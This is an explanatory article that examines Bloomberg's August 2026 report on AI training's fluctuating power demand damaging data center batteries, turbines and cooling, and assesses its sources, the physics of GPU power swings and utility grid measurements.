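# How AI's volatile power demand damages data center equipment: Bloomberg's August 2026 report and the evidence behind it

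## What did Bloomberg report, and what must a reader know to follow it?

AI data centers house thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, and the largest house hundreds of thousands. They use a great deal of electricity, and their demand can rise and fall steeply every few seconds while they train a new model. On 6 August 2026, Bloomberg published *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* by Naureen S. Malik (2026). Malik reported that these swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out much earlier than expected, which is already delaying or curtailing work at some sites, and that the swings could also destabilize power grids.

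She reported that cranks, the parts that turn a piston's motion into rotation, have broken off small gas engines. She also reported that gas turbines have cracked in Memphis and in the UK, and that some operators have had to replace batteries within weeks. But the article mentions cooling systems only in its first sentence, without identifying a site, a broken part or a witness.

Malik attributed the swings to training, which makes all the GPUs in a cluster work and pause together. A week earlier, the Uptime Institute had given the same explanation in *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) and ruled out inference (the everyday use of a finished model) as a source of similar patterns.

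### Who said what

Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts in the US and Europe, among them power suppliers, data center developers, grid operators, investors, insurers and regulators. Almost all of them, she wrote, said that the physical stresses on the facilities were evident. That is broad support for the claim that the stress exists. The claims of actual breakage rest on far fewer people, and Malik did not name several of them. Her main factual claims, and the people behind them, are these:

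| Claim | Source | Named? |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far too soon | Malik's own summary | No source given |
| Half the demand of a 1-gigawatt data center can come and go every few seconds | Shannon Miller, Mainspring Energy | Yes |
| Demand at times spikes as much as 50% above design capacity for a split second | Drew Baglino, Heron Power Electronics | Yes |
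| Cranks on small gas engines at data centers have broken off | "Several" interviewees | No |
| Gas turbines at Colossus, the Memphis site of the AI company xAI, developed cracks | One interviewee | No |
| Turbines have cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, GeoPura | Yes |
| Cracks or wear can cause arc flashes (current jumping between conductors), which may damage chips | Jennifer Scanlon, UL Solutions | Yes |
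| Some smoothing batteries have needed replacement within months or even weeks | Uptime Institute and other people who work with operators | In part |
| New sites use too little equipment that could steady the power flow | "Several" interviewees | No |
| A planned campus in West Texas will get power in 2028 instead of 2027, to allow more engineering time | Chris James, Joulent | Yes |
| Some data centers are running only about 80% of the time | One person involved in financing them | No |
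| Downtime costs from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute | "Estimates" | No |
| Data centers can cause oscillations that damage equipment elsewhere on the network | Sreemant Roy, Schneider Electric | Yes |
| About three quarters of the load models for 33 gigawatts of data centers are inadequate | A September report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Yes |

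Several of the named speakers work for companies that sell a remedy. Baglino's Heron Power is developing equipment to manage power fluctuations in the next generation of servers from the chipmaker Nvidia. Mainspring works on microgrids (small local power systems) for data centers, and GeoPura provides hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth the power flow at some sites. Jon Parrella, who told Malik that equipment cannot swing as fast as AI demand does, runs the energy-storage developer Terraflow Energy. Roy is a power-quality expert at Schneider Electric, a large maker of electrical equipment. These companies can hope to sell more if the problem looks worse, so their figures need checking against measurements. Their testimony still has some value, because an operator with a cracked turbine is likely to call such a company, and its staff may see failures that nobody publishes.

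The Uptime Institute advises electricity suppliers and data centers on standards and reliability. It doesn't sell batteries or turbines, but it does sell research, and only its clients can read the full text of its July paper on power fluctuations. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, near Denver, publishes its reports for free and runs a test site for the US Department of Energy where developers can try out their equipment under AI loads. Martha Symko-Davies, a program manager there, spoke to Malik about the test site but is not quoted on damage. Scanlon's company tests and certifies technology, but she described something that can happen and gave no example of it happening. The Uptime Institute is therefore the main named source reporting premature wear that doesn't sell smoothing equipment.

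Perhaps the largest gap is that no owner or operator confirmed, on the record, a failure at its own site. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, did not respond to Malik's questions. Such silence is weak evidence either way, because operators have good commercial reasons for it when investors and lenders are already nervous about the money going into data centers. A Utility Dive article that argues for long-duration batteries says such failures are neither theoretical nor rare, but "just aren't public (yet)". That may be true, but the claim is hard to check while the failures remain private.

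Malik published no failure data. An engineer trying to learn whether power swings break turbines unusually often would want the number of turbines running at AI sites, the number that cracked, and the same two figures for turbines that carry a steady load. An inspection report linking a particular crack to power swings would also help, but the article has none. The chart in Insurance Journal's 12 August reprint shows AI chip sales and the growth of power demand.

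The reprints of Bloomberg's report add no new sources. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is an AI-generated digest of the press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the report. In the first version of the report, James linked the extra engineering time in West Texas to Microsoft's demand for 99.999% reliability. The version in Carrier Management leaves out Microsoft and adds a statement from James that nobody can build data centers and their power supply independently of each other.

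### Power, energy and frequency

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Miller compared a 1 GW data center to a city the size of Boston. Much of the official evidence on data centers comes from NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid under US federal oversight. According to its draft *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), many sites now exceed 100 to 500 MW, and developers are proposing single campuses of 1 to 2 GW or more.

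Energy is power multiplied by time, and public debate about AI and electricity is mostly about energy. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 consumption of the world's data centers at 416 terawatt-hours, which works out to an average of about 47 GW. An annual total does not show how much power demand swings from moment to moment. Suppose a 1 GW site falls to half its demand for two seconds and then recovers. The energy it did not use equals one second of full operation, too little to show up in an annual total. Yet some machine upstream had to shed 500 MW, the output of a fair-sized power station, and then pick it up again. *From Grid to Chip* likewise calls annual energy and peak demand insufficient for judging a data center's effect on a power system.

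Generators must adjust their output as demand changes because wires store practically no energy, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Most large generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand suddenly exceeds the power going into these machines, they supply the difference from their rotational energy and slow down. If demand suddenly falls, they speed up. NERC notes that large deviations in either direction can damage generators and make some more likely to disconnect, which may turn a small imbalance into a large one.

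Inertia is the energy stored in all this rotating metal, and it buys time. The more of it a system has, the more slowly the frequency moves after a given shock:

rate of change of frequency = (normal frequency × power imbalance) ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

A sudden drop in demand makes frequency rise much faster at a data center that runs on its own turbines than at one connected to a large grid. In an illustration with round numbers, a 1 GW site powered entirely by 1 GW of its own turbines suddenly halves its demand. If the turbines store four seconds' worth of their rated output as rotational energy, a fairly typical figure, they hold 4 gigawatt-seconds. The frequency starts to rise at 60 × 0.5 ÷ (2 × 4), or 3.75 hertz a second, and keeps rising until the controls cut the fuel or a battery absorbs the surplus. On a grid with 100 GW of the same turbines running, the same drop in demand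 would make the frequency start to rise only a hundredth as fast.

### From the power plant to the GPU

Power from a distant plant travels over transmission lines at more than 100,000 volts, but a GPU works at about 1 volt. Several machines in between bring the voltage down, and each carries the power the GPUs draw.

The site's electrical system joins the public grid at the point of interconnection. In the layout NERC describes, a main power transformer there lowers the voltage to between 13,800 and 34,500 volts. Smaller transformers then lower it again, to 415 or 480 volts in the design that *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) examines.

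The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes next, and keeps the servers running when the incoming supply fails or dips. In the common "double-conversion" type, a rectifier turns alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into alternating current for the servers. A battery between the two feeds the inverter when the supply fails, so the servers run without interruption. The battery typically lasts several minutes. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) states that the backup generators, often diesel engines, start a few seconds after the supply is lost. Some large operators instead put the batteries in the racks beside the servers, a layout Facebook introduced.

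After the UPS, distribution units divide the power among the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current, often at 48 volts. Small converters next to each chip then lower the voltage to between 0.8 and 1.2 volts, according to *EasyRider* (2026). A rack full of ordinary processors used to peak at about 30 kilowatts, but AI racks now draw more than 100 kilowatts, and designers are preparing for racks of 1 megawatt.

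The battery in a conventional UPS does not smooth power swings in normal operation. The rectifier draws whatever the servers need at that moment, and the battery is held in reserve for a fault. As *EasyRider* explains, circuits close to the processor smooth out events shorter than a millisecond and the UPS bridges a failure of the supply, but neither is meant to smooth a swing that lasts for seconds. Unless somebody adds equipment or software to smooth it, much of such a swing passes back through the racks, the UPS and the transformers to the generators.

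How much of a power swing reaches each point in the site has to be measured. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, distinguishes four places to take a reading: the computers' own activity logs, the rack, the main switchboard and the point of interconnection with the grid. Evidence from one does not by itself establish what happens at another. This matters for Baglino's figure of 50% above capacity, because a real spike at the chip may be much smaller at the edge of the site.

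Cooling equipment usually sits on separate circuits. Its pumps, chillers and fans can take as much as 10 to 20% of the total power, according to Song and colleagues, and most of the pumps and fans run on their own electronic drives. A swing in the GPUs' demand therefore reaches the cooling system mainly as heat, rather than directly through its wiring.

Some data centers generate their own power. Fortune (2026) reported an average wait of four years for a grid connection in the US, and developers who cannot wait install gas turbines or gas engines on the site, often with batteries. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) describes the move toward this on-site generation, known as "behind the meter", as one of the most consequential changes in the turbine market. Some of these sites also have a grid connection, and others have none. When demand swings at a grid-fed site, thousands of generators across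 a wide region share the change, whereas a handful of machines must absorb all of it at an isolated site. The broken cranks that Malik reported came from engines generating power at data centers, and one would expect mechanical damage to appear first at such sites.

### Repeated swings and sudden load drops

People often confuse two problems with data centers' demand. One is the power swing, the main subject of Malik's article, which begins inside the data center when thousands of GPUs start or stop computing together. Swings repeat every few seconds for as long as training lasts, which can be weeks, and the site stays connected to the grid throughout.

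A load drop begins on the grid, when lightning or a fallen branch causes a short circuit on a transmission line. The voltage dips over a wide area for perhaps a tenth of a second, until circuit breakers disconnect the line. The protective controls in many data centers respond by switching the servers to batteries and then to generators. The grid loses hundreds or thousands of megawatts of demand at once, and the loss may last for hours, although the GPUs may keep computing throughout.

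On 10 July 2024, a fault on one line in Northern Virginia and several failed attempts to restore it led data centers to drop about 1,500 MW in this way. NERC, quoted by the American Public Power Association, compared the effect to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. A much larger drop followed in the same region on 22 July 2026. Cheerla puts it at about 3,800 MW. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas under NERC, gives a figure of roughly 3,000 MW and records a rapid rise in frequency across the whole eastern grid. Malik's article, published two weeks later, does not mention the event, which provides no evidence about worn batteries or cracked turbines.

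The remedies also differ. Software that keeps GPUs busy between bursts of computing can flatten the swings in power demand, and changing the UPS settings can keep the site connected during a voltage dip, but neither remedy fixes the other problem.

Part of the confusion comes from official documents that treat both problems together. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) names large load reductions and significant oscillations in a single sentence, as joint reasons for the alert NERC issued on 4 May 2026. An engineer at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, kept the two apart in a list of incidents prepared for a webinar of the CIGRE US National Committee (2025). For the Virginia utility Dominion, the list has two events of about 1,500 MW in which data centers disconnected and, as a separate item, one oscillation. The cause can also be hard to identify because, as Cheerla points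 out, a recorder at the point of interconnection measures the change in demand but cannot always show whether the computing paused or the site switched to its backup supply.

Malik's passage on the grid mixes the two in the same way. Roy's warning about damaging oscillations concerns swings, while the NERC alert she cites next responds to load drops as well as swings. She also wrote that the alert required big data centers to act, but its seven actions apply to "registered entities", the companies on NERC's compliance register. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), also covers grid-connected data centers that have their own generators.

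## Why does training an AI model make power demand swing?

A language model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its training text well. One GPU would take far too long, so developers divide the data among thousands of GPUs that adjust the same weights together. The GPUs all compute at the same time, then all exchange their results at the same time. Exchanging results takes much less power than computing, and power demand swings mainly because the GPUs alternate between the two.

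### Inside one training step

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe the cycle that training repeats:

1. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its own share of a batch of data through the model and makes predictions.
2. In the backward pass, it works out how a change in each weight would change the errors in those predictions. The result is a long list of numbers, the gradient.
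3. The GPUs exchange gradients in an operation known as an all-reduce, which leaves every GPU with the same average.
4. Each GPU uses that average to update its copy of the weights.

In its simplest form, the update is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first GPU, N is the number of GPUs, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The average needs a gradient from every GPU, so if one GPU is late, the others cannot start the next step with up-to-date weights. Developers can let the GPUs continue with old weights, but Choukse and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate and training less likely to settle on a good result.

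The forward and backward passes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This work keeps a GPU's arithmetic units almost fully busy, so the chip draws close to its thermal design power (TDP). During the exchange those units have little to do, and power can fall close to the idle level. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, an Nvidia H100 GPU with a TDP of 700 W drew 696 W in a stress test and 72.5 W when idle. A GPU in the middle of an exchange probably draws somewhat more than the idle level, because its memory and network links are still working.

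Engineers try to hide the exchange by sending the first gradients while the GPUs are still computing the rest, so power dips only during the part they can't hide, called exposed communication. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, attribute the swings in large training jobs to this exposed communication, based on Meta's experience with 83,000 GPUs in a 150 MW data center. The amount varies by job. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) presents a run in which GPU power stayed consistent during training and dropped only when the job saved a checkpoint. However, the models were fairly small, and slow sampling can also hide short dips. Choukse and colleagues say that most jobs that divide the data in this way still have a significant pause at the end of each step.

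### Job starts, checkpoints and failures

Other changes in demand are less frequent than those within each training step, but often larger. At a checkpoint, all the GPUs may stop computing while the job saves the model's state. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes pauses in training during which a facility's power demand falls from nearly full toward an idle level of 20 to 25% within seconds, then rises again just as quickly.

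A checkpoint dip lasts tens of seconds according to the Uptime Institute, but typically a few milliseconds according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, an analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Both figures may be right for different systems. Some software copies the model's state into nearby memory and writes it to slower storage in the background, so the GPUs can resume almost at once.

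Failures are harder to plan for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on about 16,000 GPUs, reports that a single GPU failure may force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on 70,000 GPUs would stop more than 30 times a day, although more reliable hardware or fault-tolerant software would lower the number.

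When a job stops, power demand drops sharply and stays low until the GPUs have reloaded the last checkpoint. Vercellino and colleagues saw a loading period of about three minutes at the start of fairly small jobs, before power settled into its working pattern. When a long run ends, most of a site's demand can also disappear at once if no other job is ready to use the GPUs.

Meta's July 2024 paper was also an early public description of the problem. Meta reported that tens of thousands of GPUs might raise or lower their power together when a job started or stopped, or while they waited for a checkpoint or data exchange to finish, causing fluctuations of tens of megawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the cluster as 24,000 H100s with 30 MW of computing capacity, so a swing of that size would have been most of its load. According to the Uptime Institute, the industry had noticed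 the erratic demand in 2023.

### Why one large job does not average out

Millions of appliances in a city switch on and off every minute, but the city's total demand changes slowly because they switch at different times. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that power grids have relied on this "load diversity" for more than a century. Even in a heat wave, when most households run their air conditioning, the compressors in different houses start and stop at different moments. A conventional data center also benefits from load diversity, because it serves many unrelated users.

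When N machines vary in step, the typical fluctuation of their total power grows with N, but when they vary independently, it grows only with the square root of N because their ups and downs partly cancel. For example, if 70,000 GPUs each spend half their time at one power level and half at another, 700 W lower, each GPU is always 350 W away from its own average. If the GPUs vary independently, their total typically differs from its average by 350 W × √70,000, or about 0.09 MW. If they vary in step, it differs by 350 W × 70,000, or 24.5 MW, which is about 265 times as much.

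Vercellino and colleagues' measurements show that servers running a real training job together raise and lower their power use in step. They ran the same fine-tuning job (further training of an existing model) on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, and the variability of its power grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers' power had varied independently, using eight times as many would have raised the variability only about 2.8 times. The largest run used 64 GPUs, so the results confirm the mechanism but are weak evidence of how big the swings are at a large site.

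Power demand can swing even if the GPUs are not perfectly aligned. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues found that different GPUs and racks reached their power peaks milliseconds apart. This smooths the shortest spikes but barely affects a dip lasting a second. A Google chart reproduced by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues shows fluctuations of about 15 MW at an AI data center and 1.5 MW at a cloud data center.

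Power swings partly average out when a site runs several separate training jobs. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) considers a group of jobs that together draw about 15 MW. Starting them at random times instead of keeping their cycles closely aligned cut the standard deviation of total power from 0.93 to 0.55 MW. But jobs that share a power limit might fall into step as the limit slows them down. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) explores this possibility, which remains theoretical.

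### What operators have measured

The most direct published evidence comes from Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, companies that build and run AI training systems. They measured the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100 servers and found that it repeatedly swung between high and low levels.

Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second. An abrupt rise and fall in power combines a basic frequency with weaker components at multiples of it, so the upper figure doesn't necessarily mean that the job completed three steps a second. For example, a job that switches between high and low power in a 2.5-second cycle, with equal time at each level, has its main component at 0.4 hertz and smaller ones at 1.2 and 2.0 hertz, all within the measured band.

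Choukse and colleagues also broke down the power of a server built with GB200 chips, the generation after the H100. GPUs accounted for more than half of it, so a fall in GPU power shows up clearly in the power of the whole server. (The chips can also exceed their TDP for some milliseconds, which is a separate and much faster effect.)

Vercellino and colleagues object that the published power profile is normalized, so it shows relative power rather than megawatts, and covers only a few minutes. The recording also comes from the racks, so it cannot show how much of the swing reached the grid.

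The frequency of the swings varies between training jobs. Choukse and colleagues give a range from once a second or less to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, found a cycle of 10 to 13 seconds in training recordings from the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, cite swings at 0.05 to 1 hertz and say faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz can occur within the compute phase. A new model or a different number of GPUs can therefore change the frequency at the same site, which matters for any machine sensitive to a particular frequency.

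### A 100 MW example

Using one example from here on makes it easier to compare the effects on different equipment. Suppose one job occupies 70,000 GB200 GPUs, each drawing about 1,000 W while it computes. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues first planned for 960 W per GPU and later raised the limit to 1,020 W. They budgeted 49.2 kW for a rack of 36 GPUs, including its processors and other parts. At that rate, 70,000 GPUs need about 96 MW, or roughly 100 MW, not counting cooling and most of the network.

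During the exchange, each GPU's power draw falls by about 700 W, to 300 W. This cuts the job's demand by 49 MW, while the rest of the equipment in the racks draws about as much as before. Demand therefore alternates between 100 MW and about 50 MW. It stays at each level for 1.25 seconds, so a full cycle takes 2.5 seconds, which is a frequency of 0.40 hertz. The job goes through 34,560 cycles a day and would complete about a million in a month. That total is realistic, since Meta's training schedule for its largest Llama 3 model ran to 1.2 million steps.

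The depth of the swing is plausible too. Shannon Miller of Mainspring Energy described the same proportion to Bloomberg, and Krajacic and colleagues use a profile that varies between 50 and 100% of rated load. They also cite reports of variations between 10 and 100%. In a more extreme calculation, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that H100s fall from 700 W to about 100 W. Demand from 100,000 of them would then swing by 66.7 MW, including power supply losses.

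The equal split between high and low power is less realistic, because most jobs spend more time computing than exchanging. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes that computing takes 80% of each step. The split affects how strongly the job pushes at its basic frequency. For a square wave, this follows from the formula that Krajacic and colleagues use:

amplitude at the basic frequency = (2 × swing ÷ π) × sin(π × share of the cycle at high power)

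With a 50 MW swing, the amplitude at the basic frequency is 31.8 MW for an equal split and 18.7 MW for an 80% share. The example is therefore fairly harsh for equipment that responds mainly to that frequency. It also assumes no software fills the dips and no battery absorbs them.

### Do inference and reinforcement learning cause similar swings?

The Uptime Institute's view is that inference, or running a trained model, does not cause these swings. This is plausible because requests come from unrelated users at different times, so their power demands are unlikely to rise and fall together. Krajacic and colleagues also expect smaller fluctuations from inference than from training, since fewer servers may work in sync.

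The power draw of individual inference servers does fluctuate, though. For each request, a model first processes the whole prompt at once ("prefill"), then produces the answer piece by piece ("decode"). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that GPUs run at maximum power during prefill but often at less than half that during decode. Vercellino and colleagues recorded sudden drops in power on a server with four H100s while it answered a steady stream of requests.

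Xie and colleagues compared how quickly power varied in five such recordings, each from a single server. Inference had a peak at about 0.75 seconds, but variation faster than a second made up less than 1% of the variation in GPU power. Most of the variation took place over tens of seconds or longer when requests arrived one after another, as they would from users, but over 1 to 10 seconds, as in training, when the server received all its requests at once. Large batches of stored requests may therefore produce faster power changes than a chatbot does, although they warn against treating five recordings as typical of all AI work.

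Generators and the grid are affected by the total of these changes across a site. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models that total as depending on how closely the servers coincide in switching between prefill, decode and idling. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at an inference site and at a site running training jobs, and found that the ratio of peak to average demand was about 9% lower for inference. But their simulation used one-minute steps, so it could not have shown a swing lasting a few seconds.

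*Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) explains why inference can still cause substantial changes in power demand over short periods as it takes a larger share of a site's work. Jobs that can wait in a queue absorb bursts of activity, but inference has to respond quickly, so it passes users' bursts on to power demand more directly. The Uptime Institute's statement is therefore reasonably accurate for regular, site-wide swings every few seconds, but it does not mean that inference demand is steady.

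Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. The model generates many responses, a scoring system evaluates them, and a training phase then adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Generating the responses can use most of the energy. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites the open model Olmo 3 32B. This later stage of training used 17 times as much energy for the model's reasoning version as for its instruction-following version, largely because of the responses the reasoning version had to generate.

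The length of those responses varies, so one step may involve much more work than the next. GPUs that finish early may also have to wait for the longest responses before the weights can change. The resulting swings should be slower and less regular than those in the example, though the training phase should still have the usual synchronized steps. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* measured average power in each phase on 32 H100s, too few to test this for a whole site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning will push inference onto larger groups of GPUs working together, and that power fluctuations from inference will also become a problem, though a smaller one than those from training.

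## How large and fast are the swings outside the server racks?

Malik wrote that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can power up and down "on a millisecond basis". In the same article, Drew Baglino put the swings at 50% above design capacity for a split second, and Shannon Miller said half of a gigawatt site can flicker on and off every few seconds. The article gives no measurement for any of these claims.

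### Milliseconds at the chip, tens of milliseconds outside the rack

A single GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, according to *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit association of grid engineers. The power supplies in the rack slow the change down. Their capacitors store a little energy, and a control circuit sets how much current they take from the alternating-current side. When the GPUs suddenly need more power, the capacitors provide it first, and the input current stays at its old level for one or two grid cycles before rising. Texas Instruments (2026), which makes parts for power supplies, says power supplies must level their input current in this way.

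One or two cycles last 17 to 33 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid and 20 to 40 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid. Meier and colleagues give a limit of about 50 milliseconds, and Cheerla concludes that a whole facility cannot ramp much faster than that. The two findings are not independent, because Cheerla relies on the ESIG report, which cites Li and Li's *AI Load Dynamics* (2025). Meier and colleagues also write that one machine's failure can remove 30 to 50% of the active load "within microseconds". That is hard to reconcile with their own limit, unless they mean the power reaching the GPUs rather than the power entering the racks.

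The delay does little to protect a generator. In the 100 MW example, a fall of 50 MW spread over 50 milliseconds is still a ramp rate of 1,000 MW per second. The swing also stays almost as large as before. If each step up or down takes T seconds instead of happening instantly, the part of the swing at frequency f is multiplied by:

sin(π × f × T) ÷ (π × f × T)

With T at 0.05 seconds, a swing at 0.40 hertz keeps more than 99.9% of its size, while a ripple at 10 hertz loses over a third. Malik's statement is therefore right about the chips. Outside the racks, the change probably takes tens of milliseconds, which is still very fast for a machine with a heavy shaft.

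### Brief peaks above TDP

Choukse and colleagues explain that GPUs can also draw more than their TDP for about 50 milliseconds, as long as their average over a full second stays within it. In *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, an Uptime Institute paper, Bizo (2025) links these peaks to the pauses in training. During a pause, the chip builds up spare thermal and electrical capacity, which it uses to run faster for a short time when computing resumes. Thousands of GPUs resume together, so their peaks come at nearly the same time.

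Choukse and colleagues say that designers usually intend the rack's power supplies to hide these peaks from the rest of the site, although some designs may let them through. Power supplies can hide a peak but not a swing because a swing involves much more energy. If a GPU drawing 1,000 W overshoots by half for 50 milliseconds, the extra energy is 500 W × 0.05 s, or 25 joules. To level the swing in the 100 MW example, where each GPU alternates between 1,000 and 300 W, the power supply would have to absorb and release 350 W per GPU for 1.25 seconds at a time. That is about 440 joules per GPU, more than 17 times as much.

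### What does 50% above "design capacity" mean?

A data center has several design capacities, and an excess of 50% means something different for each:

| Design capacity | Rated or planned level | 50% above it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rating (GB200 at its highest setting) | 1,200 W | 1,800 W |
| Rack budget (Meta, 36 GPUs) | 49.2 kW | 73.8 kW |
| Main switchboard (Meta) | 3 MW | 4.5 MW |
| Whole site (Baglino's example) | 1 GW | 1.5 GW |

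The claim is easiest to believe of a chip, since the overshoots that Choukse and colleagues describe last about a split second.

How far a rack's power draw can exceed its budget depends on how the operator set that budget. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues calculated that a rack would draw 72.1 kW with no allowance for parts running below their maximum. That is 47% more than the 49.2 kW they budgeted, which could fairly be described as an excess of nearly 50%. But the 72.1 kW is a theoretical total, and they budgeted less because they thought it highly unlikely that all the parts would peak together.

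Bizo looked at a denser rack, Nvidia's own design with 72 GB200 GPUs and a maximum rating of 132 kW. He estimates that, in the worst case, its demand can jump from between 60 and 70 kW to more than 150 kW, and repeated overloads can reach 20% above the rating. He also writes that load swings can reach 150%, a figure that compares the top of a swing with the bottom, not with capacity. It is unknown whether Baglino's number is related to this.

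Baglino clearly meant the whole site, because he said a 1 GW facility may use 1.5 GW. That would require an unlikely coincidence. In the 100 MW example, the GPUs draw about 70 MW, and nothing would make the rest of the equipment overshoot with them. For the site to reach 150 MW, every GPU would have to exceed its normal 1,000 W by about 71% at the same moment, and the power supplies would have to pass on the entire peak. The GPUs at Meta did not peak at exactly the same moment.

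Bizo expects storage, network and cooling equipment to dilute the peaks further. He considers a margin of 10 to 15% above rated power sufficient for a whole cluster. His figures come from hardware specifications and data that companies disclosed to the Uptime Institute, and his published power profile is a simulation. They are still better supported than Baglino's figure, which rests on one executive's word. A 50% excess at the site connection looks unlikely unless "design capacity" means a budget set well below what the equipment can draw.

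### How much excess could Meta's equipment take?

Meta set such a budget. Its GB200 chips can run at up to 1,200 W, but Ardestani and colleagues set a lower limit because more chips at lower power gave about 11% more total computing than fewer chips at full power. Raising all 83,000 GPUs from the later limit of 1,020 W to 1,200 W would increase demand by about 15 MW, or 10% of the data center's 150 MW. Removing the limit would therefore cause far less than a 50% excess, not counting the brief peaks above TDP.

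Ardestani and colleagues also calculated each main switchboard's headroom, which is its rated power minus the power planned for everything connected to it. Headroom averaged about 160 kW on a 3 MW switchboard, or roughly 100 W per GPU, and 13% of the switchboards had less than 50 kW. A lasting excess of 50% would need 1.5 MW, more than nine times the average headroom.

A split-second excess is different, because circuit breakers respond to how long an overload lasts as well as to its size. Ardestani and colleagues give these tolerances, citing earlier studies:

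| Equipment | Overload | Time before the breaker trips |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that feeds a few racks | 10% | 17 minutes |
| Panel that feeds a few racks | 40% | 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 15% | 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 20% | about 45 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 100% | about 30 seconds |

A peak of 50% lasting 50 milliseconds would not trip any of these breakers. Data centers could therefore have such peaks without constantly tripping their breakers, and the lack of constant trips is not evidence against Baglino's claim.

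Meta's routine monitoring would probably miss such a peak too. The power supplies report one-second averages, and the software that reduces GPU power when a switchboard nears its limit uses a seven-second average. Meta's engineers checked the power supplies' readings by connecting an oscilloscope, which records electrical signals in fine detail, to the input of a rack, and found that the readings overstated the rack's average demand. Ardestani and colleagues accept brief excesses in one part of the data center, but write that the same excess across the whole cluster would be unsustainable.

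### Dominion's recordings from the grid side

Miller's statement is better supported, at least inside the data center, where Choukse and colleagues recorded deep, repeated swings. Meier and colleagues put the baseline demand of AI training sites at 60 to 70% of peak, which would make ordinary swings 30 to 40% of peak.

The strongest public evidence from the grid side is *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (2026) by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, written mostly by engineers at the Virginia utility Dominion. Of the 19 published sets of field evidence that Cheerla lists on data centers and other large computing loads, it is the only one that shows a slow, regular pulse in a data center's normal demand. Most of the others concern faults on the grid, and two concern faster oscillations caused by power electronics.

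The investigation began one evening in July 2025, when a line went out of service in an area with many data centers, leaving a single line to supply it. Power on the remaining line was swinging by 10 to 15 MW, and alarms went off intermittently when the flow reached 90% of the line's safe limit. Dominion had seen equipment controls become unstable on a weakened grid before, so its staff suspected the same problem.

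Mishra and colleagues used synchrophasor data, time-stamped measurements of voltage and current taken many times a second. After the outage, the line showed strong new oscillations at 0.40 hertz and its multiples. The engineers traced them to one of two supply connections at a data center rated at 100 MW. The other connection showed none because the data center had temporarily moved its demand to the first.

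A 24-hour recording then ruled out instability. The data center's power demand had been pulsing before the line failed and kept the same pattern afterwards. The pulsing had paused briefly just before the outage, which made the outage look like the cause. The failure had pushed the whole pulse onto one line, where it became obvious. Farther into the grid, the pulse spread over several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no significant response.

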